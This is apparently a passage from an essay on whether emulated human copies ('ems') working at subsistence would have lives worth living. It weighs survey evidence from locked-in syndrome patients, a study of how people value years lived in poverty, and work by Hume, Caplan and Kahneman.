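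Bruno and colleagues found that people who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner, leaving a happier group behind. Asking the same people twice helps separate these explanations. Of the thirty people who rated their lives in both surveys by Rousseau and colleagues, eleven gave a higher rating the second time, ten gave the same rating and nine gave a lower one. That doesn't look like steady improvement, but most of them had already been locked in for years by 2007, so any adapting may have happened earlier. The two French samples probably overlap, so we shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

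Even with these gaps, locked-in people seem to rate their lives much higher than most of us would predict. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), reports that relatives and carers also underestimate patients' well-being. In the Polish study, most of the carers were partners or close relatives who lived with the patient, and they still overestimated how depressed the patients were.

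People can also miss the suffering of someone close to them. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people said they were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff. A doctor who knows from the other surveys that locked-in people are often happy might be less likely to ask about pain.

### Happy without wanting rescue, and the reverse

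The table's last two columns match less closely than one might expect. Only half of the French respondents who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues say this makes the reports of happiness harder to interpret. Some of these people may have been less happy than they said. But a person can also enjoy her life and still feel she has had enough of it, or not want to risk surviving in a worse state.

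In Poland, the mismatch was reversed. Eight of the 19 patients rated their lives below 0, meaning nearer to the worst they had known than to the best, yet 17 of the 19 would choose an invasive ventilator again. The other two used a breathing mask and would choose that again. So at least six people rated their lives below 0 and would still choose the invasive ventilator that kept them alive. They resemble the unhappy, life-loving uploads that Armstrong feared, though nobody had selected them for loving life.

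People who score below 0 may still have lives worth living, because 0 on this scale is the midpoint between the best and worst times a person remembers, not the neutral point used for the lawyer's posts. Someone who has always been comfortable could score −1 and have a good life, and someone who has lived through a war could score +1 and have a bad one. Scores would be especially hard to interpret for a copy of Cora, because the best period it remembers comes from Cora's own life, which included a comfortable childhood and long holidays.

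Twelve of the Polish patients had first gone on the ventilator in an emergency, and several had received no information about it beforehand. Their later approval is about as strong as retrospective endorsement can be. However, the doctors were rescuing people who already existed and would otherwise have died, which a firm ordering another copy is not doing.

### What poverty is worth

Ems at subsistence would be poor rather than paralysed. In the Melbourne Institute working paper *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries how much extra life would make up for being poor.

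Imagine that you have a painless disease that will kill you in ten years. A drug would give you fifteen years instead, but it is so expensive that you and your household would spend all fifteen in poverty. Call the value of a year at your present income 1, and let *θ* be the share of that value that poverty takes away, so that a year in poverty is worth 1 − *θ*. Ignoring any preference for having good things sooner, you should take the drug if

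15 × (1 − *θ*) > 10,

which means that *θ* must be below one third. The researchers varied both numbers of years to find out how large *θ* was for different people.

Most respondents valued a year in poverty far less than an ordinary year. When the drug was free, 8% had no interest in it. This rose to 27% if the drug would cost half of their household's income and to 53% if it would leave them poor. The median value of *θ* was 0.95 and the mean 0.71, so a year in poverty was worth about a twentieth of an ordinary year to the median respondent and a little under a third on average.

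This counts against the view that most people would find subsistence lives attractive. It can't show whether people think such lives are worse than nothing, because Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead. They assign a *θ* of 1 to people who say that life in poverty isn't worth living and never accept the drug on those terms.

Most of the respondents were also guessing what poverty is like, much as the emergency staff were guessing about paralysis. They had to have internet access, were better educated than their compatriots and mostly weren't poor. Adjusting for education made little difference, and neither did showing some people photographs of poor households. But in Nigeria, by far the poorest of the seven countries, the median *θ* was 0.64, compared with 0.89 in the United States in the same round of the survey. Nigerians may know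 better what poverty is like, or they may have less to lose by becoming poor.

Some people may have refused for their family's sake. When asked why they didn't want a drug that would halve their household's income, many mentioned its effect on their family. A parent might rather die in ten years than make her children poor without thinking that a poor life is nearly worthless. A copy without dependants wouldn't have this reason to refuse.

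One of the other questions involves neither the drug nor the respondent's own family. Decerf and colleagues asked respondents which of two whole lives people in their country would choose for themselves, and 67% thought those people would prefer fifty years free from poverty to seventy-five years in poverty. This is closer to the choice an original faces when she compares posts for her copies. But both options are lives, so we can't tell from the answer whether people think seventy-five poor years are better than never existing.

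We can also ask people who are already poor. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) compares average incomes with answers to the Gallup World Poll from 2006 to 2008, and finds that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living. Sen worried that deprived people learn not to complain, but if they do, it evidently isn't enough to hide the difference between countries. The finding doesn't contradict Hanson's view that most poor people in history have had lives worth living, because it compares national averages, and someone can be dissatisfied with her standard of living and still be very glad to be alive.

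None of these respondents was thinking of Hanson's kind of poverty, in which workers needn't go hungry or fall ill. If people dread poverty mostly because of hunger and illness, the survey makes em life look worse than it would be. But the survey may be a fair guide if they mainly dread having no savings and no time to themselves.

### Living it again, or skipping it

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character suggests asking your friends whether they would live the last ten or twenty years over again. He predicts that they would say no, but would expect the next twenty to be better. If he is right, many people want to go on living because of the future they hope for rather than the life they have had. Cora's copies would find it harder to hope for a better future, since they can watch older copies already living the next twenty years.

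People may also choose a life for reasons other than happiness. In *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, a blog post replying to Hanson, Caplan discusses surveys that asked Americans whether they would choose to be born in 1950 or 1990, and which would make them happier. Most answered 1990 to both questions, but among those whose two answers differed, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. Other respondents expected to choose money over sleep, friends and a shorter commute, even though they thought this would make them less happy.

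Hanson suggests that we expect to be happier doing things others approve of. Caplan thinks social pressure distorts what people say about their choices even more than what they say about their happiness, because others care more about whether we do the right thing than whether we feel the right way. If Caplan is right, we should trust a copy less when it says it would choose its job again than when it says how the job feels.

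Asking people which parts of their day they would skip gets closer to how those parts feel. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an unpublished study in which people said whether they would skip what they were doing at that moment if they could. They would have skipped roughly 40% of their day. People might skip a dull train journey just to get to the beach sooner, so those hours weren't necessarily worse than nothing. A better question would make clear that skipping an hour shortens life by an hour, and that any work in it still gets done.

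An em could, in a sense, skip an hour of work by making a spur to do it and carrying on with no memory of it, though the spur would still live through that hour. If ems kept doing this with contracts, it would suggest that they don't enjoy drafting them.

### From volunteers and patients to copies

An emulation of a human brain should share that brain's quirks, and much of this evidence should therefore apply to ems. If Cora tends to judge a day by its worst and last moments, her copies will too.

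The percentages carry over to copies much less well. If an employer copied only the 22 students who chose the long trial, every copy would probably make the same choice. The proportion preferring more pain would rise from 69% to 100% without anyone's judgement getting worse. Copying only the 47 happy people in the French survey would distort its result in the same way.

The disability studies are persuasive partly because nobody chose their subjects for being easy to please. Injury and illness happen to all sorts of people, and many of them turn out to live well in conditions they would once have dreaded. Critics should therefore be slower to assume that a copy's life is bad because they would hate living it. But the findings give weaker support to an employer who says his copies will adapt. Bruno and colleagues think locked-in people may need up to a year before their well-being settles,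 and a spur that lasts an hour has no time to adapt.

In the cold-water experiment, Kahneman's students turned a dial to show how much discomfort they felt from second to second. A copy could do the same while it worked, and an employer who wanted to know how the hours feel could compare that record with what the copy says at bedtime. Cora might report less discomfort than other people would, because she is cheerful or doesn't like to complain. Her record should still show which of her hours are worse than others, and whether a pleasant last hour is making her forget them.
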